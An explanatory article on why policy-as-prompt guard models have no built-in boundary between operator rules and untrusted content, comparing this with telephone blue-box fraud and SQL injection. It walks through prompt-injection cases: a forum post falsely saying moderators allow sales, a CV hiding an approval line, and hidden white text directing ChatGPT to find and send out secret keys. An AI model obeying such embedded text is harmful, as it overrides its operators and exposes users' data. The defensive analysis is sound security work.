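# Policy and user content in a single prompt: why policy-as-prompt guard models have no built-in boundary between rules and data

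## What a policy-as-prompt guard reads and where each part comes from

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a text breaks a set of rules. Companies use them to screen what people type into chatbots, what the chatbots reply, and what members post on forums and review sites. In a policy-as-prompt guard, the operator (whoever runs the guard) writes the rules, called the policy, in ordinary language and sends them to the model along with the text to be judged, called the content. The model's answer, called the verdict, is usually a label such as "violates" or "does not violate".

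The operator trusts the policy but has no reason to trust the content. The model receives both as one piece of text, so a sentence in the content that reads like a rule can change the verdict. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows untrusted text as an instruction. This is a problem for guards in particular because their job is to handle untrusted text.

A guard's placement determines whose text it screens. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks a user's message before the main model processes it. An output guard checks the model's reply and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some products use only one of these guards, and a single model can score both the message and the reply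 in one call. On a forum with no chatbot, the guard screens posts.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

A traditional safety classifier never receives the text of its policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a model on the labeled examples. The model has to infer the distinction between safe and unsafe content from what the unsafe examples have in common.

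O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, automate much of that work. They write out a policy with allowed and disallowed behaviors, have a large language model generate safe and unsafe prompts from it, and fine-tune a small classifier on at most 5,000 of them. The policy shapes the training data and then drops out of the picture. The resulting classifiers take up less than a gigabyte and run 14 times faster than GPT-4, which they also beat on public test sets. (The same team trains a multi-policy version that does get a short policy description with each prompt, so the line between the two kinds of guard is not perfectly sharp.)

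Rules learned in training are hard to change. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but never to prescribe. A classifier trained to flag medical questions will keep flagging the wellness advice until someone assembles new data and retrains it. Some rules are also too specific to one business for any vendor to have trained on them. No standard list of harms includes unauthorized refunds, for example, but *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Air Canada was held legally responsible after its chatbot mistakenly offered them to customers.

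A policy-as-prompt guard lets the operator change the policy by editing a text file. OpenAI recommends the approach for harms that are new or still changing, for subtle domains, and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses the term "policy-as-prompt" for its design, a guard that stops software developers from pasting passwords, personal data or confidential business information into AI coding assistants. The policy is 106 lines long, and Park, Kim and Shim took it from first draft to final version in about 15 minutes of editing, with no retraining.

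On 927 test prompts, the guard blocked or sent for review 96.5% of the prompts it should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 3.0% of the harmless ones. Park and colleagues then removed the policy and left the model unchanged. The share it caught fell to 60.1% when they replaced the policy with a one-line request to classify the prompt, and to 59.2% when they replaced it with irrelevant Wikipedia text of the same length. The gain therefore came from the policy's content, not from the model's weights. Operators want a guard whose verdicts change with the words in the prompt, but this also means that a stranger's words in the same prompt could change them.

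OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its more flexible policy-as-prompt model, and that the model is slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a hard internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and must label the content correctly under all of them to score a point. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, slightly ahead of the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. Since guards of this kind make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to mislead them, any measurement of attacks has to account for that baseline.

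### From Llama Guard to the decision models of 2026

The design goes back at least to December 2023, when Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) released Llama Guard, which was built at Meta on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its policy came partly from training and partly from the prompt. The team trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses, labeled under one policy with six unsafe categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm. The guard's prompt also listed the categories every time, and an operator could replace them with others, with or without a few examples of each.

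Inan and colleagues altered the training data in two ways to get the model to use the list of categories in its prompt. Sometimes they deleted categories that were irrelevant to the example. Other times they deleted the categories that the example violated and changed its label to "safe". The same conversation could therefore be unsafe under one prompt and safe under another, so the model had to learn to base its label on the rules supplied.

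A guard model can accept a new policy and still apply it poorly. Hoover and colleagues wrote a test set of 543 conversations with business-specific rules, and Llama Guard 3, a later version, got an F1 score of 13.1% on it. (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so a low score means many misses, many false alarms or both.) They trained their own DynaGuard models on about 40,000 different policies to teach them to follow unfamiliar ones.

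OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on October 29, 2025, in two sizes with open weights. OpenAI developed it from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which was trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labeling tasks. Before giving a verdict, gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which the developer can read. OpenAI suggests using it, for example, on a video game forum that has its own rule about posts discussing cheating.

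Five months later, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a downloadable set of teen safety policies written as prompts, for use with gpt-oss-safeguard or other reasoning models. The policies cover six topics: gore, sexually explicit material, unhealthy ideas about the body, risky stunts, romantic or violent roleplay, and products that minors may not buy. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and tells developers to adapt them.

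Several more guards with operator-supplied rules followed in 2026. *SingGuard* (2026), from June, describes an input made up of moderation instructions, an active policy, the content and a required output format. In July, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced a three-billion-parameter model that treats moderation as a yes-or-no question. The accompanying paper, *Shieldstral* (2026), puts an instruction, a question and the content into one structured prompt and gets back a single score. NVIDIA's guard in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), from August, accepts a custom policy as free-form text. Even a guard with a built-in policy can be given a different one. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) replaced Llama Guard 4's native categories with the social network Bluesky's content policy by passing new categories and definitions through the software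 that fills in the model's prompt.

The newest releases mostly change the output. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes "decision models", which are fast enough for live chat because they return scores for predefined answers and skip the written response. PolicyLM, released in October 2026, reads the operator's policy and scores several categories in one pass. Later that month, Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced another decision model that takes the operator's criteria in plain language. Speed and price have improved a good deal since Llama Guard, but the operator still supplies the rules as text.

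### Assembling one input

Suppose a pet owners' forum has a policy against selling live animals. A member offers two snakes for sale in a post and adds that the moderators are allowing sales this week. The forum's software has to turn the policy and the post into input for a guard model, roughly as follows.

1. **The policy.** The operator writes down the ban, says what counts as a sale, and perhaps gives examples on either side of the line (a post asking how to feed a snake is fine). Policies for gpt-oss-safeguard often have headings for instructions, definitions, criteria and examples.
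2. **The wrapper.** This is the connecting text around the policy and the content. It states the task and indicates where each part begins and ends. Often it comes ready-made from the company that trained the guard.
3. **The content.** The software copies the post into a slot in the wrapper, or into a message of its own. All of the post goes in, including the remark about the moderators.
4. **The output format.** Some line of text tells the model how to answer. In Llama Guard's prompt it asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and a list of violated categories on the second. Sometimes the operator does not write this part at all. The page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guards, explains that the library adds a short output instruction of its own to the end of the operator's policy.
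5. **Conversion to tokens.** A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, which the model handles as a number. If the input consists of several messages, a chat template first joins them, adding role markers that label each one as, for example, system or user text. A tokenizer then turns the whole thing into one list of numbers.

The model processes that list and predicts what comes next, one token at a time, so its verdict is a continuation of the sequence that held the policy and the post. In the sample code on OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, for example, the program gets back one sequence containing the input followed by the model's answer, and has to cut off the input before printing the answer.

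OpenAI's announcement describes the model as taking two inputs at once, a policy and the content. That is a fair description of what a developer sees. The same two-part picture appears in the mathematics of guard training. Hoover and colleagues train their model to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(r,x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y \mid r, x)\right]$$

where *r* is the set of rules, *x* the conversation under judgment, *y* the correct label and θ the model's weights. In words, the model should give a high probability to the correct label, given the rules and the conversation. On paper *r* and *x* are separate variables. In practice a template pastes them into one text, call it *T*(*r*, *x*), and the model computes the probability of *y* given the tokens of *T*. Whatever separation there was in the formula now has to come from the tokens and from what the model learned in training.

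### Three layouts in use

Llama Guard's prompt is a single message divided by text tags. The task comes first, followed by the unsafe categories between an opening and a closing tag, the conversation between another pair, and finally the output instructions. Artificial Analysis reproduces a template with the same structure for one of NVIDIA's guards. The snake post would go between the conversation tags, and the operator's text would resume after it. The tags are made of ordinary characters that anyone can type. The layout is also fairly easy to adapt. To test Llama Guard on arbitrary business rules, Hoover and colleagues added a category called "Policy Violations" and pasted the whole policy inside it.

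With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers usually put the policy in the system message and the content to be judged in the user message. In an example from Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, the system message contains a one-sentence policy against requests for credentials or secret keys and the two answers the model may return. The user message contains only the request to be judged. PolicyGuard and the Mozilla.ai library do the same. The chat template separates the two messages with role markers that the model was trained to treat differently. In the forum example, the ban would go in the system message and the snake post in the user message.

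The third layout mixes the two, possibly by accident. It appears in *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a page of sample code from Groq, a company that hosts open models. The system message contains a policy for detecting prompt injection, which includes quoted examples of forbidden commands. It ends with a placeholder for the user's input and a request for the answer, but the sample also sends the content separately as a user message. None of the three versions of the code (JavaScript, Python and curl) fills in the placeholder, so the model receives it as printed. In the one example shown, the model still returns the right verdict.

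If a developer copies the sample and fills in the placeholder, the snake post ends up in the system message, under the same role marker as the ban on sales, and possibly in the user message as well. Nothing would look broken, because the forum would still get its verdicts, and the developer might reasonably think that the system message was reserved for the operator.

The parts have no standard order, either. Artificial Analysis tested IBM's Granite Guardian with the content first and the criteria after it, as IBM documents. Hoover and colleagues' prompt for Google's ShieldGemma also puts the conversation before the policy.

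### Who writes each part, and who relies on whom

By the time the forum's input reaches the model, it may contain the words of four or five different authors.

| Part | Usual author | In the forum example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The operator, or an outside body whose policy the operator adopts | The ban on sales of live animals |
| Wrapper and role markers | The guard's developer | The statement of the task and the dividers around the post |
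| Output instruction | The operator, the guard's developer or a software library | The request to answer "violates" or "does not violate" |
| Content | A member of the public | The offer of two snakes and the remark about the moderators |

The forum's operator trusts the first three rows, more or less knowingly. An operator who adopts one of OpenAI's teen policies relies on OpenAI and the outside groups that advised it, including Common Sense Media, and one who uses a library relies on whoever wrote its output instruction. The operator does not trust the member who wrote the post, which is why the forum has a guard. An output guard checks a reply written by another AI model, but the operator has little more reason to trust that reply, because it may repeat text the model received from a user or a web page.

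Some operators state this explicitly in the policy. Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that instructs the model to classify only the user's message and never follow instructions inside it, and Park and colleagues included a similar line in theirs. Such a line is sensible, but it is still text in the same sequence as the content it warns about.

The correct verdict on the snake post is "violates", because the member is selling live animals and the policy has no exception for this week. The remark about the moderators is part of the content the guard has to judge, and at most it is a claim by someone who would benefit if the forum accepted it. A guard that returns "does not violate" has treated the remark as an amendment to the policy. The remark can cause this error without giving an order, just by stating what the rules are this week.

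If the moderators really are allowing sales this week, the operator should say so in the policy, which takes a minute in this design. "Does not violate" is then the correct verdict. The forum's rules should change only when the operator edits the policy, not because of what a seller writes in a post.

The forum's software relies on the verdict and has little means of checking it. PolicyGuard blocks a prompt whenever the classifier times out or returns an answer that the software cannot parse, and the Mozilla.ai library also treats an unreadable verdict as a failure. These precautions catch missing or unreadable verdicts, but a mistaken "does not violate" in the correct format still passes, and the forum lets the snakes be offered for sale.

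## Telephone control tones and the idea of in-band signaling

The forum's guard receives the operator's rules and a stranger's post in one sequence. The American long-distance telephone network once had a similar weakness. The tones that controlled its switching equipment traveled over the same lines as callers' voices, and some callers learned to make the tones themselves. Engineers call it in-band signaling when control signals share a path with the data they control, and out-of-band signaling when the control signals have their own path.

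### What the tones did

Long-distance calls traveled over trunks, the lines between telephone exchanges. For each call, the exchanges had to pass on two kinds of information, which Smith, in *the dangers of in-band signalling*, calls address signaling (the number the caller wants) and supervision (whether someone has answered or hung up). Early systems signaled a hang-up by changing the current in the wire, but that required a separate wire for each conversation. Once telephone companies put many conversations on the same pair of wires, they needed a signal that could travel with the sound.

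Weaver and Newell (1954), in *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling*, describe the solution used by the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies. An idle trunk carried a steady tone, at 2,600 Hz in the newer of two versions. The equipment switched the tone off to start a call and back on to end it. This needed no extra bandwidth and no special equipment along the route. Another Bell design put the tone at 3,700 Hz, just outside the voice path, but Smith explains that equipment had to detect and recreate that tone wherever circuits were rearranged.

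The equipment usually sent the number itself by a faster method. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes how it played two of six tones at a time, with each pair standing for a digit or one of a few control signals. All six tones were in the range of the human voice.

Trunks carried any sound in that range, whoever made it. In *Phone Phreaks* (Russell), a National Public Radio program from the early 1970s, a maker of illegal tone generators called blue boxes explained the procedure. The caller dialed a toll-free number and played 2,600 Hz while it rang. The distant exchange treated the tone as a hang-up and cleared the line. The caller then signaled that a number was coming and sent the ten digits followed by a start signal, and the exchange put the new call through. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) points out that the caller's local exchange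 had received no hang-up signal and kept the connection open. Its billing records showed only a toll-free call.

Bell's engineers had thought mostly about accidental imitation of the tones. In one series of observations, Weaver and Newell counted 69 false signals on 2,600 Hz receivers. Speech caused 48 of them and an adult's whistle caused two. Nearly all the speech errors came from the long "e" in words like "feet". The designers reduced such errors by requiring the tone to last a minimum time and by having energy at other voice frequencies counteract it in the receiver. Speech spreads its energy over many frequencies, so it rarely passed both tests. A caller who deliberately played a clean tone passed them easily, because the tone could be held long enough and had little energy at other frequencies.

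### Changing the tones, hiding them and moving them

In *Secrets of the Little Blue Box*, Rosenbaum (1971) describes how the blue-box maker he calls Al Gilbertson found the frequencies in a technical journal at an engineering library and had a working device about twelve hours later. Gilbertson told Rosenbaum that Bell had since withdrawn the issue from libraries. By then people were passing around cassette recordings of the right tones and lists of organ keys that produced them.

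Better secrecy would only have delayed the discovery of the tones. Callers could sometimes hear them in the background after dialing. Joe Engressia, who was blind and had perfect pitch, discovered as a child that whistling cut off a recorded announcement, and worked out by experiment how to dial that way. Russell concludes that others would probably have found the frequencies by trial and error too.

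New frequencies would have had the same weakness, because any voice-band tone that a trunk could carry between exchanges could also come from a caller's mouthpiece. Switching to them would also have been expensive, since the single-frequency system had equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

Bell caught some of the people committing electronic fraud. Gum and Oxford, in *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article in a Bell System magazine, count 160 arrests and 144 convictions in 1976. They put provable losses at a million dollars a year and concede that actual losses may be many times higher. Policing made the fraud riskier, but the exchanges still responded to the tones.

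The solution was to move the signals off the voice path. In May 1976 Bell connected exchanges in Madison and Chicago with a new system, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling, in which the computers that ran the exchanges sent each other digital messages over separate data links. AT&T's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling Intertoll Signaling Links* (1978), an internal manual, describes messages that carry a label identifying the trunk, along with the instruction or the digits. If a caller whistled 2,600 Hz into a trunk controlled this way, the person at the other end would hear the tone, but it would not control the trunk. According to the manual, the system reduced blue-box fraud, but eliminating it completely would require removing all old-style signaling from the network.

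Separate signaling predates 1976. Dahlbom and Ryan trace it to a 1922 trial in which separate telegraph circuits carried the signals for 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia. Flory reports that Bell rejected it in the 1950s as too costly and difficult. Fraud does not seem to have changed the company's mind. Ritchie and Menard mention it in half a sentence, among complaints about slow connections and expensive equipment, and say the real opportunity came when electronic exchanges needed a faster signaling system. The boundary between control signals and callers' audio was largely a by-product of a redesign that Bell wanted for other reasons.

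### Four conditions for the fault

Sharing a path is not dangerous by itself. A push-button landline phone sends audible dialing tones over the same wire as the caller's voice, and nobody minds, because the caller is entitled to dial and pays for the call. The blue box worked because four conditions held together:

1. Control and data travel over the same path.
2. The receiver recognizes control by its form and not by its source.
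3. Someone the operator has no reason to trust can write to the path.
4. The receiver has authority that the writer lacks.

Ordinary push-button dialing does not meet the last condition, but the blue box did, because it let callers do something only a distant exchange was supposed to be able to do, which was to route calls without charging for them.

The forum meets the first condition plainly, since the ban on sales and the snake post reach the guard as one list of tokens.

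Recognition by form is harder to judge for a guard. The telephone network met this condition completely. Rosenbaum reports that a human operator could tell Engressia's whistle from the company's tone, while the switching circuit could not. A guard has more information, since role markers can label the policy and the post. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and a remark in a post that the moderators are allowing sales this week reads much like a line the guard's operator might add to the policy. The guard meets the condition to the extent that such wording changes its verdict despite the markers, which has to be measured for each model.

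The third condition holds because any member can post, which a forum has to allow. The fourth also holds, because the seller cannot approve a post that breaks the rules, but the forum's software publishes whatever the guard passes. The guard cannot send money or delete anyone's files, but someone who wants to sell two snakes only needs it to pass the post.

### Schneier's argument about language models

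The best-known version of the comparison is in security technologist Bruce Schneier's May 2024 essay, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. Schneier argues that AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but could not stop this class of attack while voices and commands shared a channel. He sees the same mixing of data and commands behind several other vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, where text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Prompt injection is the latest case, and although developers can block any one attack once they know about it, there are endless others.

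Schneier credits the fix to Signaling System 7, which became a telephone standard in the 1980s, although Bell's own separate signaling network was already running by then. Schneier argues that language models cannot be fixed the same way because people want their input to change what a model does, and a model that ignored its prompt would be useless. The defenses Schneier expects are therefore piecemeal, such as cleaning up inputs, limiting what a model is allowed to do, and training other models to recognize attacks. Schneier notes that these other models also need protection from prompt injection, which applies directly to guard models because they are often the ones used to recognize attacks.

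At the end of the essay, Schneier expects that an AI researcher will someday work out how to separate the data and control paths, and advises caution until then. This is in some tension with the claim that mixing them is what makes the models useful. Both can be true if only some of the input needs to act as commands. A guard's operator, for example, wants the policy to control how the guard judges, and never a post. An email assistant is a harder case, because its user may want it to carry out a request in a colleague's message. Schneier's claim therefore applies less to guards than to assistants, though whether anyone can build the boundary into a model remains an open question.

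A year later, Schneier (2025) was more pessimistic. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes how a researcher named Bargury hid instructions in a shared document, in tiny white text. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, the hidden text directed it to search the user's files for secret access keys and send them out. Schneier wrote that no AI system acting on a user's behalf was secure against such attacks, and that any AI that may encounter untrusted input is vulnerable. That includes guard models, since almost all the content they check is untrusted. But one successful demonstration shows only that an attack is possible, and an operator choosing between two guards needs to know how often attacks work.

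### Where the comparison fails

The telephone network had only 16 signals to protect: the 15 possible pairs of six tones, plus the 2,600 Hz tone. An engineer could list them all and build a filter for them. Weaver and Newell's equipment already contained a filter that removed the signaling frequency, and on certain calls an operator's speech passed through it with only slight impairment. In an interview that accompanied Gum and Oxford's article, an unnamed phone phreak claimed that Bell had equipment that could stop 95 to 98 percent of blue boxes at the source. The claim may have been a boast, but it was plausible.

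Nobody can write such a list for a guard. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, points out that almost any English text can be an instruction to a language model. A filter has some chance of finding program code, because code looks different from ordinary prose. But the remark in the snake post is an ordinary sentence, with no command and no unusual characters. CERT.at concludes that screening text for such passages would take another language model, and that this will not work. That conclusion is too strong if it means that screening never catches anything, since an incomplete filter can still be useful. It is right, though, that no filter could cover every possible instruction the way one could cover 16 tones.

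The old exchange's switching circuit responded to frequency and duration, and it could not be trained to tell the company's tone from a good copy. A guard has an advantage because it can use context, as the human operator did when listening to Engressia. It may have learned that people selling things on forums sometimes misstate the rules, or that a policy change is unlikely to arrive in the middle of an advertisement. Developers can train it to do this better, so its resistance to directives in the content is a matter of degree, whereas a blue box either worked on a trunk or did not.

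The more serious difference is that the telephone network never had to interpret what callers said. Once Bell had moved its signals off the voice channel, the exchanges could carry speech simply as sound. A guard model has to interpret the content, because a post offering a snake and a post asking how to feed one must get different verdicts. The post therefore has to affect the output, but in the way the policy specifies.

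The forum's software also can't remove the remark about the moderators before the guard reads the post. It would have to understand the post to tell which words were a claim about the rules and which were part of the offer.

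## SQL injection and what a parameterized query does that a prompt cannot

Database programmers have solved a problem close to the guard's. A forum's search page has to use whatever name a visitor types, just as the guard has to interpret the snake post. In both cases, a stranger's text should affect the result without changing the instructions. Programs send queries and commands to most databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, a visitor's text becomes part of a command. Programmers have known about this problem for nearly thirty years and have a dependable defense, the parameterized query.

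### A name that breaks a search

Suppose the pet owners' forum lets visitors search for posts by author. Its software stores the beginning and end of a query and pastes the name in between. For a member called Garcia, the database receives this:

```
SELECT title FROM posts WHERE author = 'Garcia'
```

The query asks for the title of every post whose author is Garcia. The single quotation marks show where the name starts and stops.

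The database receives the query as plain text and has to work out its structure. PostgreSQL's *The Parser Stage*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, describes how. A lexer splits the text into keywords, names and other pieces. A parser then applies fixed grammar rules to arrange the pieces into a parse tree, or returns an error if they do not fit. The tree for this query looks roughly like this:

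```
SELECT
    return:     title
    from:       posts
    condition:  author = 'Garcia'
```

Now a visitor searches for posts by O'Brien, and the software pastes in the name as before:

```
SELECT title FROM posts WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe is the same character as the closing quotation mark, so the lexer reads 'O' as the whole name. The word Brien then appears where the grammar doesn't allow it, and the last quotation mark opens a string that is never closed, so the search fails. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, a page in the documentation for the Python PostgreSQL library Psycopg, shows the same failure with an author named O'Reilly, where the database reports a syntax error at "Reilly".

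An attacker can exploit the same fault. Whatever a visitor types after the stray quotation mark falls outside the string, so the database parses it as SQL and, if it is valid, runs it without an error message. The visitor might add a condition that is true of every post, so that the search returns hidden posts, or add a second command that deletes a table. The database cannot distinguish the visitor's text from the forum software's own, because the software merged the two before sending the query.

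### Escaping the quotation mark

The older remedy is escaping, which means rewriting special characters so that the parser treats them as ordinary text. According to PostgreSQL's manual, two single quotation marks in a row inside an SQL string stand for one. The forum's software can therefore send `'O''Brien'` to make the database search for O'Brien.

Escaping works because SQL's grammar defines a small set of special characters. PostgreSQL's *Command Execution Functions* gives quotes and backslashes as examples and documents functions that escape them. A programmer still has to remember to call the right function every time. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, strongly discourages relying on escaping. The details of escaping differ between databases, and OWASP cannot guarantee that it stops every injection.

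Even developers who wrote a database's grammar can make mistakes when escaping text for it. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) discloses that four of its escaping functions missed quotation marks in text with invalid character encoding. An attacker could exploit this flaw if an application used the escaped text to build input for PostgreSQL's interactive terminal. The developers fixed it in February 2025.

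### Building the tree before the value arrives

A parameterized query has a placeholder where the name would go:

```
SELECT title FROM posts WHERE author = $1
```

The search now takes three steps.

1. The forum's software sends the query with the placeholder in it. The database parses it and builds the tree, with the condition "author equals the first value".
2. The software sends the name O'Brien separately, with no quotation marks around it.
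3. The database runs the query, comparing each post's author with the seven characters of O'Brien.

SQLite's *Prepared Statement Object* compares the SQL text to a program's source code and the prepared statement to the compiled program. Values are supplied after compilation and never go through the parser, so an apostrophe in a name has no special effect. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, escaping a value sent this way is neither necessary nor correct, because doubling the apostrophe would make the database search for a name with two apostrophes. If an attacker types SQL into the search box, the database searches for a member with that text as their name and presumably finds nobody.

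SQLite's developers explain that every SQL engine translates a query's text into an internal form before running it. When a visitor's text is pasted into the query, the database translates that text along with the rest. A parameterized query is translated before the visitor's value arrives, so no value can add a condition or turn a search into a deletion.

The value still determines which posts the query returns. It can also affect how the database finds them because, according to PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* documentation, the database may choose an execution plan to suit the particular value.

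Parameterized queries have limits. They accept values but not the names of tables or columns, so a program that lets visitors choose a column has to check the choice against a list of permitted ones. Some calls also only look parameterized, such as those using an option described in Psycopg's *Cursor types* that merges the values into the query before sending it to the server. Even a valid value can expose private data. OWASP points out that an attacker may ask for a record that the application is allowed to read but the attacker is not. If the forum looked up private messages by member number without checking who was asking, a visitor could enter another member's number and read that person's messages without changing the structure of the query.

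### The guard's prompt beside the query

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a text and instead followed an instruction in it. The next day Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, because programmers were building prompts by pasting strings together, as they had once built SQL queries. Preamble had already found the weakness in classification tasks, which are closer to a guard model's work than translation is. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes a private report to OpenAI on May 3, 2022.

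The forum's search and its guard correspond fairly well until the parser comes in.

| | Author search | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted text with a gap in it | The query | The policy and wrapper |
| Untrusted text for the gap | The name a visitor types | The snake post |
| Signs of where the untrusted text begins and ends | Quotation marks | Tags or role markers |
| What assigns each part its role | A parser with fixed grammar rules | The model itself, as it processes the tokens |
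| What produces the result | Running the finished query | Predicting the verdict from all the tokens |

The guard's tokenizer splits the text into tokens, much as a lexer does, but no parser then builds a structure that marks the ban on sales as a rule and the post as a value. The model has to infer what each passage is for as it produces the verdict, and the remark about the moderators is part of the text it uses to do so.

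The software around a guard can make this hard to see. In Mozilla.ai's library, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer configures the guard with a policy and then calls a separate function with the content to check, much like preparing a query and supplying a value later. But the software only keeps the policy and content in separate variables until they are joined into one sequence for the model to process.

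A program can have the model process the policy once and reuse the stored calculations for thousands of posts. This saves time, but it does not compile the policy the way a database compiles a parameterized query. The stored result is a partly processed text, with no slot that accepts only a value. When a post arrives, the model continues the same sequence and predicts a verdict from the policy and the post together.

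Willison first hoped for an equivalent of the parameterized query that would let developers send GPT-3 the instructions and the data as separate parameters. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted an instruction and an input separately, and that text in the input could still override the instruction. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that prompts with this separation were extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

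Escaping carries over to prompts a little better. If the guard's wrapper puts tags around the post, the forum's software can remove or rewrite any copy of those tags that a member types, so the member cannot close the tag early and continue in what looks like the operator's text. This is worth doing, but it would not change the snake post, because the remark about the moderators contains no special characters. Unlike SQL, natural language has no known set of characters to escape.

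Quotation marks are also weaker in a prompt than in SQL, where the grammar makes everything between them a string. A language model has only learned that people usually mention quoted text rather than act on it. Goodside suggested quoting the text to be translated and escaping any quotation marks inside it, which worked at first. Willison reports that Brian Mastenbrook soon found an input that appeared to get past this defense.

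### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous. He worries that people who know web security will assume the two problems have similar solutions.

1. SQL treats instructions and data differently. An instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query.
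2. Parameterized queries enforce this difference, so the engine can never interpret a visitor's input as an instruction.
3. A language model makes no such distinction. It only predicts the most likely next token from the text so far.
4. The SQL remedy therefore has nothing to enforce in a language model. Training a model to favor instructions, or marking which text is data, adds the distinction to a technology that lacks it.

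The main example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to judge whether a job applicant's CV meets the requirements. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This system is effectively a guard. The requirements are its policy, the CV is the content it judges, and the applicant wants a favorable verdict.

The first premise, that SQL distinguishes instructions from data, holds only after the query has been parsed. Before that, the pasted O'Brien query is a string of characters, and the database cannot determine who wrote which part any more than a guard can, which is why SQL injection is possible. But SQL has a grammar that gives every part of a query a definite role, and a way to supply values after the query has been parsed.

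The third premise is correct about how a language model produces its output, but it proves less than it seems to. A model that only predicts tokens can still predict differently depending on whether a sentence appeared in the policy or in the post, and developers can train it to do so. No rule guarantees that it will. The argument therefore establishes that a guard's prompt lacks the assurance a parameterized query gives. It does not establish how often a guard will go wrong. (David C's further claim, that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, is a prediction about future models.)

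Willison (2025) thinks the missing assurance matters a great deal. He rejects the common argument that a defense that works 99% of the time is still worth having because no security fix is perfect, since parameterized queries do protect completely against SQL injection. This is only partly persuasive for a guard. A guard makes mistakes even on posts by people who are not trying to mislead it, so its operator never had a guarantee, and stopping 99% of attempts would be a real improvement over stopping 80%. But ordinary mistakes are scattered across many posts, whereas a seller who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with other sellers.

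### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, an account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. Customers could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept its own statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to put the debugging output in that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

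This case differs from the O'Brien accident. The customer typed a file name where one was expected, and the compiler treated it as a file name throughout, so a parameterized interface would have made no difference. According to Hardy, the trouble was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

Tymshare first tried adding a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, each of which is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

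The forum's guard fits the description, since it can get a post published and the seller has no such authority. Hardy's fix for the confused compiler works because the compiler wrote two separate files, and each could have its own permission. The fix is harder to apply to the guard, which produces a single verdict from the policy and the post together. If the verdict is "does not violate", those words don't show the forum's software whether the remark about the moderators influenced it. This is why David C calls the model inherently confusable.

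### Limiting what a confused guard can do

David C concludes from this that developers should expect the model to be fooled sometimes and concentrate on limiting the consequences. Ordinary software, not a language model, should restrict what the system can do. A simple version of the rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers should therefore have no access to powerful tools. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that one proposed remedy would, as its author conceded, "massively limit" what AI agents can do.

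OWASP also recommends limiting privileges for databases, in addition to using parameterized queries, so that an attacker who gets through finds little to steal or destroy. David C makes it the main defense for language models because they have no equivalent of the parameterized query.

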